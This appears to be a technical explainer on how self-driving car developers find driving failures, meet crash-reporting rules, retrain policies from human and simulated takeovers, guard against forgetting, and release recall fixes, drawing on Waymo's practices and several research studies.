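Takeovers are a biased sample of failures. Suppose in one month a supervised fleet brakes for no reason 1,000 times and passes cyclists too closely 1,000 times. Drivers take over in 60 percent of the braking events, which are unpleasant, but in only 5 percent of the close passes, which many drivers don't notice. The log contains 600 takeovers for braking and 50 for close passes, so the braking problem looks 12 times as common.

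Now suppose drivers come to trust the system and take over in only 2 percent of the close passes. Takeovers involving cyclists fall from 50 to 20, although the car drives as before. A falling takeover rate can therefore mean that the system has improved or that drivers have become less attentive.

Drivers also decide where to use the system. Someone who switches it off every morning before reaching a school leaves no record of how it would have driven there, so the log may lack the situations in which drivers trust the system least.

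Many takeovers have nothing to do with safety. California used to require reports of every "disengagement" in testing, and companies complained that this produced large numbers of routine entries. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives this as a reason for narrowing the requirement. Test fleets now report takeovers made in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This removes routine entries, but a policy that confidently plans a path too close to a cyclist hasn't obviously malfunctioned, so a company might not report the takeover that prevented a crash.

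A driverless car has nobody to take over. California requires these cars to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but it has no equivalent requirement for near misses. A company that wants to study near misses has to find them in data it chose to keep.

Two independent sources of reports can help estimate how many failures nobody has found. If one source finds $n_1$ failures, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

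$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose review software finds 400 real failures in a month, riders report 50, and 30 are in both sets. The software caught 60 percent of the failures riders reported. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were about 667, and both sources missed about 247 of them. The true total is probably higher, because riders mostly report jolts and strange stops, which software also detects easily.

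People can also review a random sample of recordings that the software didn't flag. This can reveal common failures that the software misses, but it is nearly useless for finding rare ones. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 ten-second segments, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. A fleet that drives 3 million miles a week at an average of 20 miles an hour produces 54 million segments, so that rate would mean about 54,000 missed failures a week.

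### Waymo's critic

Waymo's answer to the lack of a driver is a model it calls the Critic, which judges how well the cars drive. Waymo described the process around it in December 2025 and added some details in August 2026. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Riders and local communities also report problems.
2. Automatic labelling software sorts the events into categories.
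3. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and retrains the driving model on them.
4. The new version drives in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
5. A safety review decides whether the new version is free of unreasonable risk. Only then does Waymo release it to the cars.

The Critic checks for safety problems and traffic violations, as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. A large version produces training examples and test sets, and a smaller version trained from it processes the logs. According to Waymo, the Critic analyzes millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, leaving the most complex cases to human engineers.

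Nearly all of this information comes from Waymo itself. Neither account gives the share of failures that the Critic finds, its false alarm rate, or the number of releases that the safety review has blocked. They also don't explain how Waymo generates the better alternatives. Outsiders can check some of the results, such as reported crashes, but good results wouldn't show which step produced them.

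The timing of the first account also gives some reason for caution. It appeared after several deadly incidents involving pets, according to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025). A Waymo spokesperson denied that the account was a response to bad press and said it was meant for the AI community.

Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". That risk remains, because Waymo adapted the Critic, the driving model and the simulator from the same foundation model. If this foundation model doesn't recognize a person lying in the road, the car drives on and the Critic may not flag the failure. If engineers then rebuild the scene from the model's list of detected objects, the person will be missing from the simulation, and any new version of the driving model will pass.

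The Critic has a large advantage over the driving model because it has hindsight. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the Critic can use the later footage to work out when the car should have slowed down. It can also use more computing time. It should therefore be good at finding wrong predictions and poor choices, but weaker on objects, signals or rules that the foundation model misinterprets throughout.

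Reports from outside the company are valuable for this reason. A Texas school district, for example, used cameras on its buses to record Waymo cars illegally passing them. Waymo could also test the Critic directly by staging failures on a closed track, adding the recordings to the ordinary logs and counting how many the Critic flags. The staged cases should include hazards that people chose without consulting any of the company's models.

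### Detection at the moment of driving

Reviewing logs helps only later versions of the software. To prevent a crash, software in the car has to detect a bad plan within a fraction of a second.

One method is to run several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Disagreement helped Guillen-Perez choose training examples, but that experiment didn't test it as a warning in a moving car. On the road, disagreement can be a false alarm, as when one model would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right.

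Another method measures how unfamiliar a situation is. A network turns the scene into a list of numbers $z$, and software compares it with the scenes used in training:

$$d^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

$\mu$ is the average of the training scenes, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary in each direction. A difference from $\mu$ counts for less in directions where the training scenes vary a lot. The car raises an alarm when $d^2$ exceeds a chosen limit.

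An unfamiliarity score can detect a scene unlike anything in training, such as a flooded street, but it doesn't measure danger. A harmless parade behind a fence may score high. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car may score low because parked cars and pedestrians are both common, even though her position and speed make the scene dangerous.

In a third method, Waymo uses a separate layer of software to check each proposed path. Checking a path is easier than choosing one because the software only has to calculate whether the car's path crosses someone else's. It can therefore catch cases where the planner detected a pedestrian but chose a bad path around her.

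Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't make clear how independent it is. The foundation model that proposes paths also produces signals and object lists used to validate them. If the layer has no other source of information about the road, it will miss any pedestrian that the foundation model misses. Waymo doesn't report how often the layer rejects a path, or how many of those rejections were mistakes.

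A checker with a 10 percent error rate would also raise far too many false alarms. A planner that replans ten times a second produces 36,000 plans an hour. If the checker wrongly rejects one good plan in 100,000, the car gets a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. To limit false alarms to one every 10,000 miles, at an average of 20 miles an hour, the checker can wrongly reject only one good plan in 18 million.

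Requiring three rejections in a row would remove many momentary errors, but it would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. It wouldn't help if the car mistook the same shadow for a pedestrian in every frame. It would be better to match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that the car eases off after a weak alarm and brakes hard only after a strong one.

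After an alarm, a supervised car can hand control to its driver, although a driver who wasn't paying attention may need several seconds to react. A driverless car has to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. It may also contact a remote assistant for advice.

A car that stops on railway tracks or in front of a fire station creates a new hazard, even if it hits nothing. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix cars that obstruct emergency crews, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Developers should therefore count fallback stops as possible failures, even when the alarm that caused them was correct.

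### Reporting duties in the United States

The main national duty to report crashes comes from the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The order was issued in April 2025, took effect that June, and runs for three years from the date of issue. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a driver who takes over just before impact doesn't remove the duty to report.

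| Result of the crash | Supervised car (Level 2) | Automated car (Level 3 and above) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
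| No impact | No report | No report |

A car can be involved in a crash without touching anyone, for instance if it brakes suddenly and causes two other vehicles to collide. The company must report alleged crashes as well as confirmed ones, including those it learns of from the news or a lawsuit. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

Companies don't have to report every failure. If a driverless car brakes for a shadow and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company doesn't have to report it. It also doesn't have to report a near miss in which a pedestrian jumped out of the way. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, explains that collecting near misses would increase the burden on companies. The agency also decided against collecting mileage. It relies on complaints and media reports to find other problems,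 and it can ask for more data once it opens an investigation.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial crash reports a year for supervised systems and 5,400 for automated ones. These totals don't show which kind is safer, because the reporting thresholds differ and the mileage is missing. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, which can leave outside researchers with little idea of what went wrong. NHTSA says some earlier reports listed the wrong kind of system.

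The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Under a national strategy that the Department of Transportation published in September 2026, NHTSA will continue to oversee crash reporting (Mondaq, *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

California approved much broader rules on 28 April 2026. They cover Level 3 and above, so they don't apply to supervised systems such as Tesla's. Companies that test automated cars must send the state monthly reports on mileage and hard braking. Depending on the permit, they must also report either system failures that led to a takeover or driverless cars that became stuck.

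The hard-braking rule covers a car that slows by at least 3 metres a second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. This excludes most residential streets, where the limit is usually 25 and a pedestrian is likely to step out from behind a parked car. It also excludes a car that brakes from 35 miles an hour to a standstill at 4.9 m/s².

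California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies once a company puts its cars into public service. The company must send the state its federal crash reports and, every quarter, its mileage and a list of cars that became stuck. For Level 3 cars, it must also report system failures that made the user take over. The article does not require regular reports of hard braking, so the state receives less information about near misses from cars carrying paying passengers than from cars still in testing.

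Reports from police and the public partly make up for this. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The state can also demand information after a credible public report, including one posted online, and can ask the company to identify every similar incident. For example, if someone posts a video of a car running a red light, the state could have the company search its whole fleet's logs for similar incidents.

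### International, European and British rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles continuously after release and report on their performance. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. An official session report, reproduced by the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring vehicles in service.

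These duties were probably not yet binding in early December 2026. WAM expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, while *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave January 2027. January is more plausible for the vehicle-approval regulation, number 185, because countries have six months to object to such a regulation when it is new. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation for countries that use a different approval system.

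The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. UN Regulation 171 imposes a similar duty for supervised systems. European authorities can therefore learn of dangerous events that the American order would leave out because no crash occurred.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how its authorized self-driving vehicles behave. It also allows the government to demand safety information and appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 not all of the duties for monitoring these vehicles were in effect yet.

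## Turning human takeovers into training corrections

After finding a failure, a developer needs an example of what the car should have done. In a supervised car, the driver often provides one by taking over. The simplest approach is to add the driver's actions to the training data and retrain, which usually helps. But drivers tend to step in late, and sometimes when nothing was wrong, so a policy that copies them can learn to brake late or to hesitate. Some newer methods therefore alter the correction before the policy learns from it. They do better than plain copying, though nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

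### DAgger

The standard way to train a policy on its own mistakes is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues introduced it in the paper that contains the $uTe$ bound on growing errors. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
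4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrain.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control the car at randomly chosen steps. This stops a weak policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger addresses growing errors by collecting training data from the situations that the policy's own driving leads to. If the policy drifts 40 centimetres to the left at junctions, the next round of training data includes examples of a car in that position and the steering that brings it back.

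Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With plain imitation, extra laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policy also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labeled those moments with the right actions, and the policy learned from them to escape.

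The second step is dangerous on a public road because it puts an unfinished policy in charge of a car. The third step, labelling, is also hard for people. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that drivers rely on feeling how the vehicle responds. When the policy has control, turning the wheel does nothing, and the expert's labels get worse. When control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to respond with a delay, and the expert may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft's controls lag.

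### Letting the human take over

In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control to the policy. Only the expert's driving during these recoveries enters the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. A safety driver watched the real road while the expert, who could see the simulated cars, used a second steering wheel. All the policies started from the same 10,000 examples, and each method then added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

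In the final test, the policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. Judging by the reported rates, the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing.

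The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers also tested whether disagreement among them could serve as a warning. They logged how much the networks' outputs varied each time the expert took over, then averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started from situations below it. Takeovers can therefore help a developer decide how much disagreement should trigger a warning, at least in a task this simple.

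HG-DAgger has two limitations that matter for customers' cars. It needs a person who can recognize danger and react quickly, as the HG-DAgger paper acknowledges. It also collects no corrected examples from the seconds before the takeover, so the policy learns how to recover from dangerous situations but not how to avoid them.

### What drivers' corrections leave out

Takeovers create a further problem for planners that predict several seconds ahead, because the training target at each moment is the path the car went on to follow. If the driver intervenes two seconds later, that target combines two seconds of the planner's driving with the driver's correction. When the car should have braked immediately, copying the target trains the planner to wait two seconds.

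An unnecessary takeover causes the opposite problem. If a nervous driver brakes behind a cyclist whom the car was about to pass with plenty of room, the log contains an example of needless braking. Enough such examples could make the car overly cautious.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*DRARL*, 2025) tried to correct for both problems. They analyzed 2,843 takeovers from automated cars in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt typical cases in the CARLA simulator. Their method looks for the moment when another road user first did something unusual. A model trained on the policy's past experience predicts where each road user could be one second later. If the model gives the actual position a probability below 0.01 percent, the method treats that moment as the start of what caused the takeover. If there is no such moment, it classifies the takeover as casual and excludes it from training.

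The policy then practises in simulation, using reinforcement learning, from the point where the cause of the takeover began. The researchers trained it on at most 5 percent of the cases and tested it on all of them. The comparison policy also used reinforcement learning but practised on replays of the original logs.

| Case | Training | Passed | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist rushing across | Replayed logs | 55% | 45% | 0% |
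| | Random starting moment | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| | DRARL | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Car cutting in after overtaking | Replayed logs | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| | Random starting moment | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| | DRARL | 81% | 6% | 13% |

When practice started made a large difference. If it started at the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved, probably because the car was already in trouble by then. If it started at a random moment, the policy hit fewer pedestrians but often stopped and stayed put. DRARL got stuck much less often, though it still did in nearly a fifth of the pedestrian cases.

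The filter for casual takeovers has weaker support. It correctly dismissed 92.5 percent of 2,400 test frames, and 99.7 percent when it considered only road users within 20 metres. But these were frames of normal driving that the researchers assumed to be casual takeovers. Real drivers may take over without good reason in busier traffic, where the filter could make more mistakes.

DRARL also looks for causes only in the behaviour of other road users. If the car misses its turn or heads for a kerb while everyone else drives normally, the method would discard the takeover as casual. Such cases may be common, since more than a third of the takeovers in the largest set described here concerned navigation.

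### Moving the correction earlier

That set comes from *Improving While Deployed* by Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who collected takeovers from production cars driving under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after a takeover. Navigation accounted for 35.8 percent of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5 percent and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 percent. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or broken paths, the team had 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours of driving.

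The cars ran an end-to-end model that uses seven cameras and lidar. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next 6 seconds and selects one. Ren and colleagues wanted to give this model better targets for the seconds before each takeover, so they generated alternative paths, scored them and then replaced some of the recorded targets.

The first group of alternatives consists of the driver's own correction, moved earlier in time:

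$$\tau_j(s)=p(s+\Delta_j)-p(\Delta_j),\qquad \Delta_j\in\{0.5,\ 1,\ 1.5,\ 2,\ 2.5\}\ \text{seconds}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, relative to its current position, and $\Delta_j$ is the time shift in seconds. The formula drops the first $\Delta_j$ seconds of the recording and moves the rest so that it starts at the car's current position.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a pedestrian 33.5 metres ahead. The driver takes over after 2 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² and stops with a metre to spare. A shift of 1.5 seconds makes the braking start after half a second:

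| Time from now | Recorded path | Shifted by 0.5 s | Shifted by 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m | 9.5 m |
| 2 s | 20.0 m | 19.5 m | 15.5 m |
| 3 s | 28.0 m | 25.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 4 s | 32.0 m | 27.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 5 s | 32.5 m | 27.5 m | 17.5 m |
| Final gap to the pedestrian | 1.0 m | 6.0 m | 16.0 m |

Both shifted paths are safer, but neither is ideal. A driver who started braking after half a second could stop at the original place by braking at a gentle 1.8 m/s². The shifted path keeps the driver's hard braking and stops 15 metres earlier than necessary. Shifting a swerve is riskier, because at this speed the swerve would begin 15 metres too soon and might take the car over a kerb. Ren and colleagues found that some of their shifted paths left the road.

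They therefore added the model's own 32 plans and three variants of each, made by stretching or shrinking the plan by random amounts. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, this gives 134 candidates for each moment.

### Scoring and replacing the targets

A separate network, the scorer, learns to rate these candidates. In normal driving, and after a takeover, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the 6 seconds before a takeover, this signal gets only a tenth of the usual weight, and a second loss lowers the score of the recorded path:

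$$\ell=\ln\left(1+e^{\,s^{*}-\tilde{s}}\right)$$

$s^{*}$ is the recorded path's score and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If the recorded path scores 2 points above the others, the loss is 2.13, and if it scores 2 points below them, the loss is 0.13. Training with this loss lowers the recorded path's score relative to the others because that path led to a takeover, but it doesn't mark any particular alternative as better.

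This signal is crude because training lowers the path's score in the same way even a tenth of a second before a takeover, when nearly all of the recorded path is the driver's own correction.

The replacement rule changes the recorded target only in the 6 seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher. In a sample of training batches, it replaced about a third of the targets in that window. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the model that propose and select paths. The scorer isn't needed in the car, so the update doesn't slow the model down.

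The team tested the scorer on 15,202 frames of ordinary driving. The paths it chose were on average 1.56 metres from the human's, compared with 5.00 metres for a random choice and 0.33 metres for the best available candidate. These recordings contained no takeovers, so the test doesn't show how well the scorer ranks paths just before a takeover, the only time its choices affect the targets.

### How well it worked

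Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 difficult scenes from takeovers they had kept out of training and had each version of the model drive through them. In the 587 scenes that ran correctly for every version, the original model succeeded 70.87 percent of the time, compared with 75.30 percent for the version trained to copy the drivers directly and 81.60 percent for the version trained with the new method. The table converts these percentages into numbers of scenes. Its fifth column gives the best result from four other methods, and the best method can differ from row to row.

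| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model | Direct copying | Best other method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 216 | 227 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 35 | 45 | 48 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 24 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 145 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
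| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 454 | 479 |

Direct copying helped overall but made the model slightly worse at handling cut-ins and obstacles, while the new method improved every category. The new method's overall lead of 37 scenes over direct copying is probably not due to chance in which scenes were tested. Even if it had fixed 137 scenes that direct copying failed and failed 100 that direct copying handled, the probability of a lead that large by chance would be only about 1 percent.

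The category results are less certain. The new method beats the best alternative by one scene in three of the five categories and trails it by one scene in a fourth. In the fifth, cut-ins, its lead is larger.

The success rate also depended heavily on the method's settings. Using three shifted corrections instead of five gave 75.93 percent on a nearly identical set of scenes, hardly better than direct copying. Using five random variants of each plan instead of three gave 78.62 percent. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark they used for the main result, so that result, 81.60 percent, is probably somewhat optimistic.

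Other traffic repeated its recorded movements, so some collisions may be false and some successes too easy. The listed checks cover collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs but not progress, so a car that stopped and stayed stopped might pass.

Ren and colleagues don't report a road trial of the updated model or how it drives in ordinary traffic, although the method is intended for updates to customers' cars.

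### Takeovers by a simulated expert

Human takeover logs are rarely public, so other researchers have a program take over in simulation. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based driver that reads the CARLA simulator's internal data. It runs alongside the policy and takes control for 2 seconds when it predicts a collision or would steer very differently from the policy. Each of five rounds produced about 5,800 to 8,600 examples.

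TakeAD first retrains the policy on these examples together with the original data, as DAgger does. It then uses preference learning, which trains a policy on comparisons between two actions instead of on a single correct one. For each takeover, the expert's action $a_w$ is the preferred one, and the action the policy rated most likely, $a_l$, is the rejected one:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid o)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid o)-\gamma\Big)$$

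The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how much the difference in probability matters, and $\gamma$ is a small margin. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the policy's mistake. Once the expert's action is the policy's first choice, the two actions are the same and the loss has no further effect.

On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, TakeAD raised the share that the policy completed on time and without violations from 25.35 to 40.83 percent. After a single round, DAgger alone reached 29.82 percent, preference learning alone 33.18 percent, and the two combined 34.88 percent. The last two figures differ by only about four routes, so the evidence for preference learning is stronger than the evidence for combining it with DAgger. The average path error rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, even though the driving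 improved.

Preference learning suits this setting because the simulated expert is nearly always right. After a human takeover, nobody knows whether the policy's plan would have failed. Ren and colleagues' own method had a success rate of 81.39 percent, compared with 76.31 percent on the same scenes for a scorer they trained on pairs that favoured the recorded path. A scorer trained without any preference signal reached 77.16 percent.

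In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to the missing seconds before a takeover. Their system, TakeVLA, builds on SimLingo, which writes a short comment before it plans a path. In the second before a takeover, the expert hasn't acted yet, so there is no driving to copy. The researchers instead trained the model to write a suitable warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. Because the model's driving depends partly on its comments, an earlier warning can lead to earlier braking. In a final stage, they trained the model with reinforcement learning in 2-second reconstructions of the takeovers.

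Over three rounds, TakeVLA raised the share of successful routes from 64.84 to 73.73 percent. In the first round, takeover data alone brought it to 68.52 percent, and all the other techniques together added only 0.3 percentage points. The warnings mainly gave the car more time, increasing the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. That average covers every road user up to 100 metres ahead of the car, so it is a poor measure of the closest calls.

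| Study | Who took over | What the policy learned from | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers of production cars | Earlier corrections and altered plans, chosen by a scorer | 70.87% to 81.60% of 587 rebuilt scenes |
| Zhou and colleagues (DRARL) | Drivers supervising automated cars | Practice starting from the cause of the takeover | 82% and 81% in two types of case, against 55% and 58% with replayed logs |
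| Liu and colleagues (TakeAD) | A program with perfect information | The expert's actions, then comparisons with the policy's own | 25.35% to 40.83% of Bench2Drive routes |
| Gao and colleagues (TakeVLA) | The same program | The expert's actions, written warnings and rewards | 64.84% to 73.73% of Bench2Drive routes |

These gains can't be compared because the tests and starting models differ. TakeAD, for example, started from a much weaker model than TakeVLA and had more room to improve.

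A program's takeovers are also easier to learn from than a person's, because the program reacts at once and never intervenes out of boredom. But it can react to hazards that the car's cameras miss, and Gao and colleagues suspect that this difference in information is why TakeVLA's later rounds brought smaller gains.

*Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Haohan Yang and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) belongs to the same line of research. Ren and colleagues cite it in connection with further training on a deployed model's own experience on the road.

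*DTCCL* (2025) creates safe and unsafe variations of each takeover by changing how nearby road users move, then trains a bus's planner to tell them apart. On urban bus routes, it improved overall planning performance by 48.6 percent compared with retraining directly on the takeovers.

A small field test suggests that a policy can learn to drive better than the person correcting it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert usually stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut in. Over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the system learned to steer behind the other vehicle instead. The test covered only one type of encounter, so it shows that such learning is possible on a real vehicle but not how often it works.

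### How an update can harm other driving

A network uses many of the same weights in every situation, so an adjustment that makes it brake for one cyclist also slightly changes what it does elsewhere. If the new data contain only corrections, nothing in training counteracts these side effects. The network may start braking for every cyclist, or get worse at an unrelated skill, such as merging. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills "forgetting".

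Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured the effects of repeatedly updating a planner. They trained two existing planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving, one group after another, then tested both on 56 scenes in log replay. The new data were ordinary human driving, not takeovers, so the results concern updates in general.

The team compared four methods. The first retrained the whole network. The second froze the network and trained only adapters, small added modules with about 1 percent as many weights as the network. The third also replayed 512 stored examples from each earlier group. The fourth trained adapters but removed the part of each adjustment most likely to affect the earlier groups. The table gives driving scores from 0 to 1.

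| Update method | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Whole network | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with filtered adjustments | 0.406 | 0.832 |

None of the updates measurably improved on the original planner. The two slight gains for Diffusion Planner were well within the margin of error and disappeared in a test with more than ten times as many scenes. Path error was again misleading. It improved in half of PlanTF's 12 training runs, but the driving score fell in all of them.

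Forgetting caused only part of the drop in performance. For PlanTF, much of the drop was already present in each group's scenes right after training on that group. Narrow retraining can therefore make a planner drive worse even in the situations it was just trained on.

### Safeguards against forgetting

Replaying old data is the best-supported way to keep a planner from failing scenes it used to pass. Of the 48 scenes that Diffusion Planner originally passed, it failed 28 after training with adapters alone but only one after training with adapters and replay. Replay helped PlanTF less, and PlanTF still failed 9 of the 32 scenes it had originally passed. The replayed examples came only from earlier updates, so replaying some of the planner's original training data might have worked better.

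In TakeVLA, Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover examples in training from 10 to 100 percent, with old data making up the rest. The policy drove best with 20 percent and worst with 100 percent. Even at 20 percent, training drew each new frame about 15 times as often as each old one on average, because the original dataset had about 3.1 million frames and each round added only 50,000.

Freezing most of the network is less dependable, because training only a few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. With adapters alone, PlanTF lost less than with full retraining, but Diffusion Planner lost more. Nearly all of Diffusion Planner's loss came from the last of the seven groups. The earlier versions averaged about 0.79, and the final one scored 0.318. Training on the groups in reverse order gave a final score of 0.776.

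Ren and colleagues froze all of the model except the parts that propose and select paths. This prevents an update from damaging the model's ability to detect pedestrians, but also from teaching it to detect one it missed. They didn't compare this approach with retraining the whole model.

Removing the 6-second window and the minimum score difference raised the share of pre-takeover targets that the scorer replaced from 34 to 78 percent. The success rate fell from 81.39 to 79.36 percent, a difference of 12 scenes out of 591. This is modest evidence that changing fewer targets helps. All the scenes came from takeovers, so the test doesn't show whether the two limits protect ordinary driving, where forgetting would do the most harm.

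Yang and colleagues describe another common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\right)$$

The first term is the loss on the new data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old one's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. TakeVLA uses such a penalty in its reinforcement learning stage but calculates it on the takeover examples, so the penalty restrains the policy most directly in the situations where the developer wants a change. Calculating it on ordinary driving as well would protect old skills more directly.

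*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* proposes a method intended to ensure that more training never makes a car drive worse. Until such a guarantee holds for large end-to-end models, developers need regression tests that compare each update with the version already on the road.

Diffusion Planner's late collapse shows that the order of updates also matters. When Li and colleagues trained both planners on all seven groups mixed together, the planners recovered much of the loss, but neither exceeded its original score. A developer with separate corrections for cyclists and roadworks is therefore probably better off combining them in one update than applying one after the other.

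## Releasing a fix and checking that it worked

An update that has passed its regression tests still has to work on public roads, where the failure it addresses may occur only once in thousands of encounters. The cars usually keep driving in the meantime, so the developer has to decide how much to restrict them, how fast to release the new software, and how much trouble-free driving to require before treating the problem as solved. Waymo's recalls since late 2025 are the best-documented examples. In two cases, cars repeated the same kind of failure after the company had updated the whole fleet.

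### From restriction to release

A careful developer works in this order:

1. Restrict the operating domain so that the cars avoid the dangerous situation.
2. Develop a remedy and test it in simulation.
3. Release it to a few cars, then to the rest.
4. Count further failures of the same class, and the number of times the cars met that situation.
5. Lift the restriction, starting in a small area.

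The first step can take less than a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather rules that day to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It decided on a recall four days later. The map and rule changes didn't alter how the car drives, so a car that reached such a flood would presumably make the same mistake. NHTSA treated the changes as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

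A narrow restriction reduces service less but depends more on a correct diagnosis. If cars have entered planned roadworks, the developer can bar them from every closure on the highway agency's list, but not from unlisted ones. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether would avoid both listed and unlisted freeway closures.

Restrictions also prevent companies from gathering evidence about a fix in ordinary service. Cars that stay off freeways never encounter a closed freeway lane, so a clean record during the restriction doesn't show whether the fix works. Companies can still gather evidence by sending out test cars with human supervisors. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo continued this testing on freeways after it stopped carrying passengers there in November 2026.

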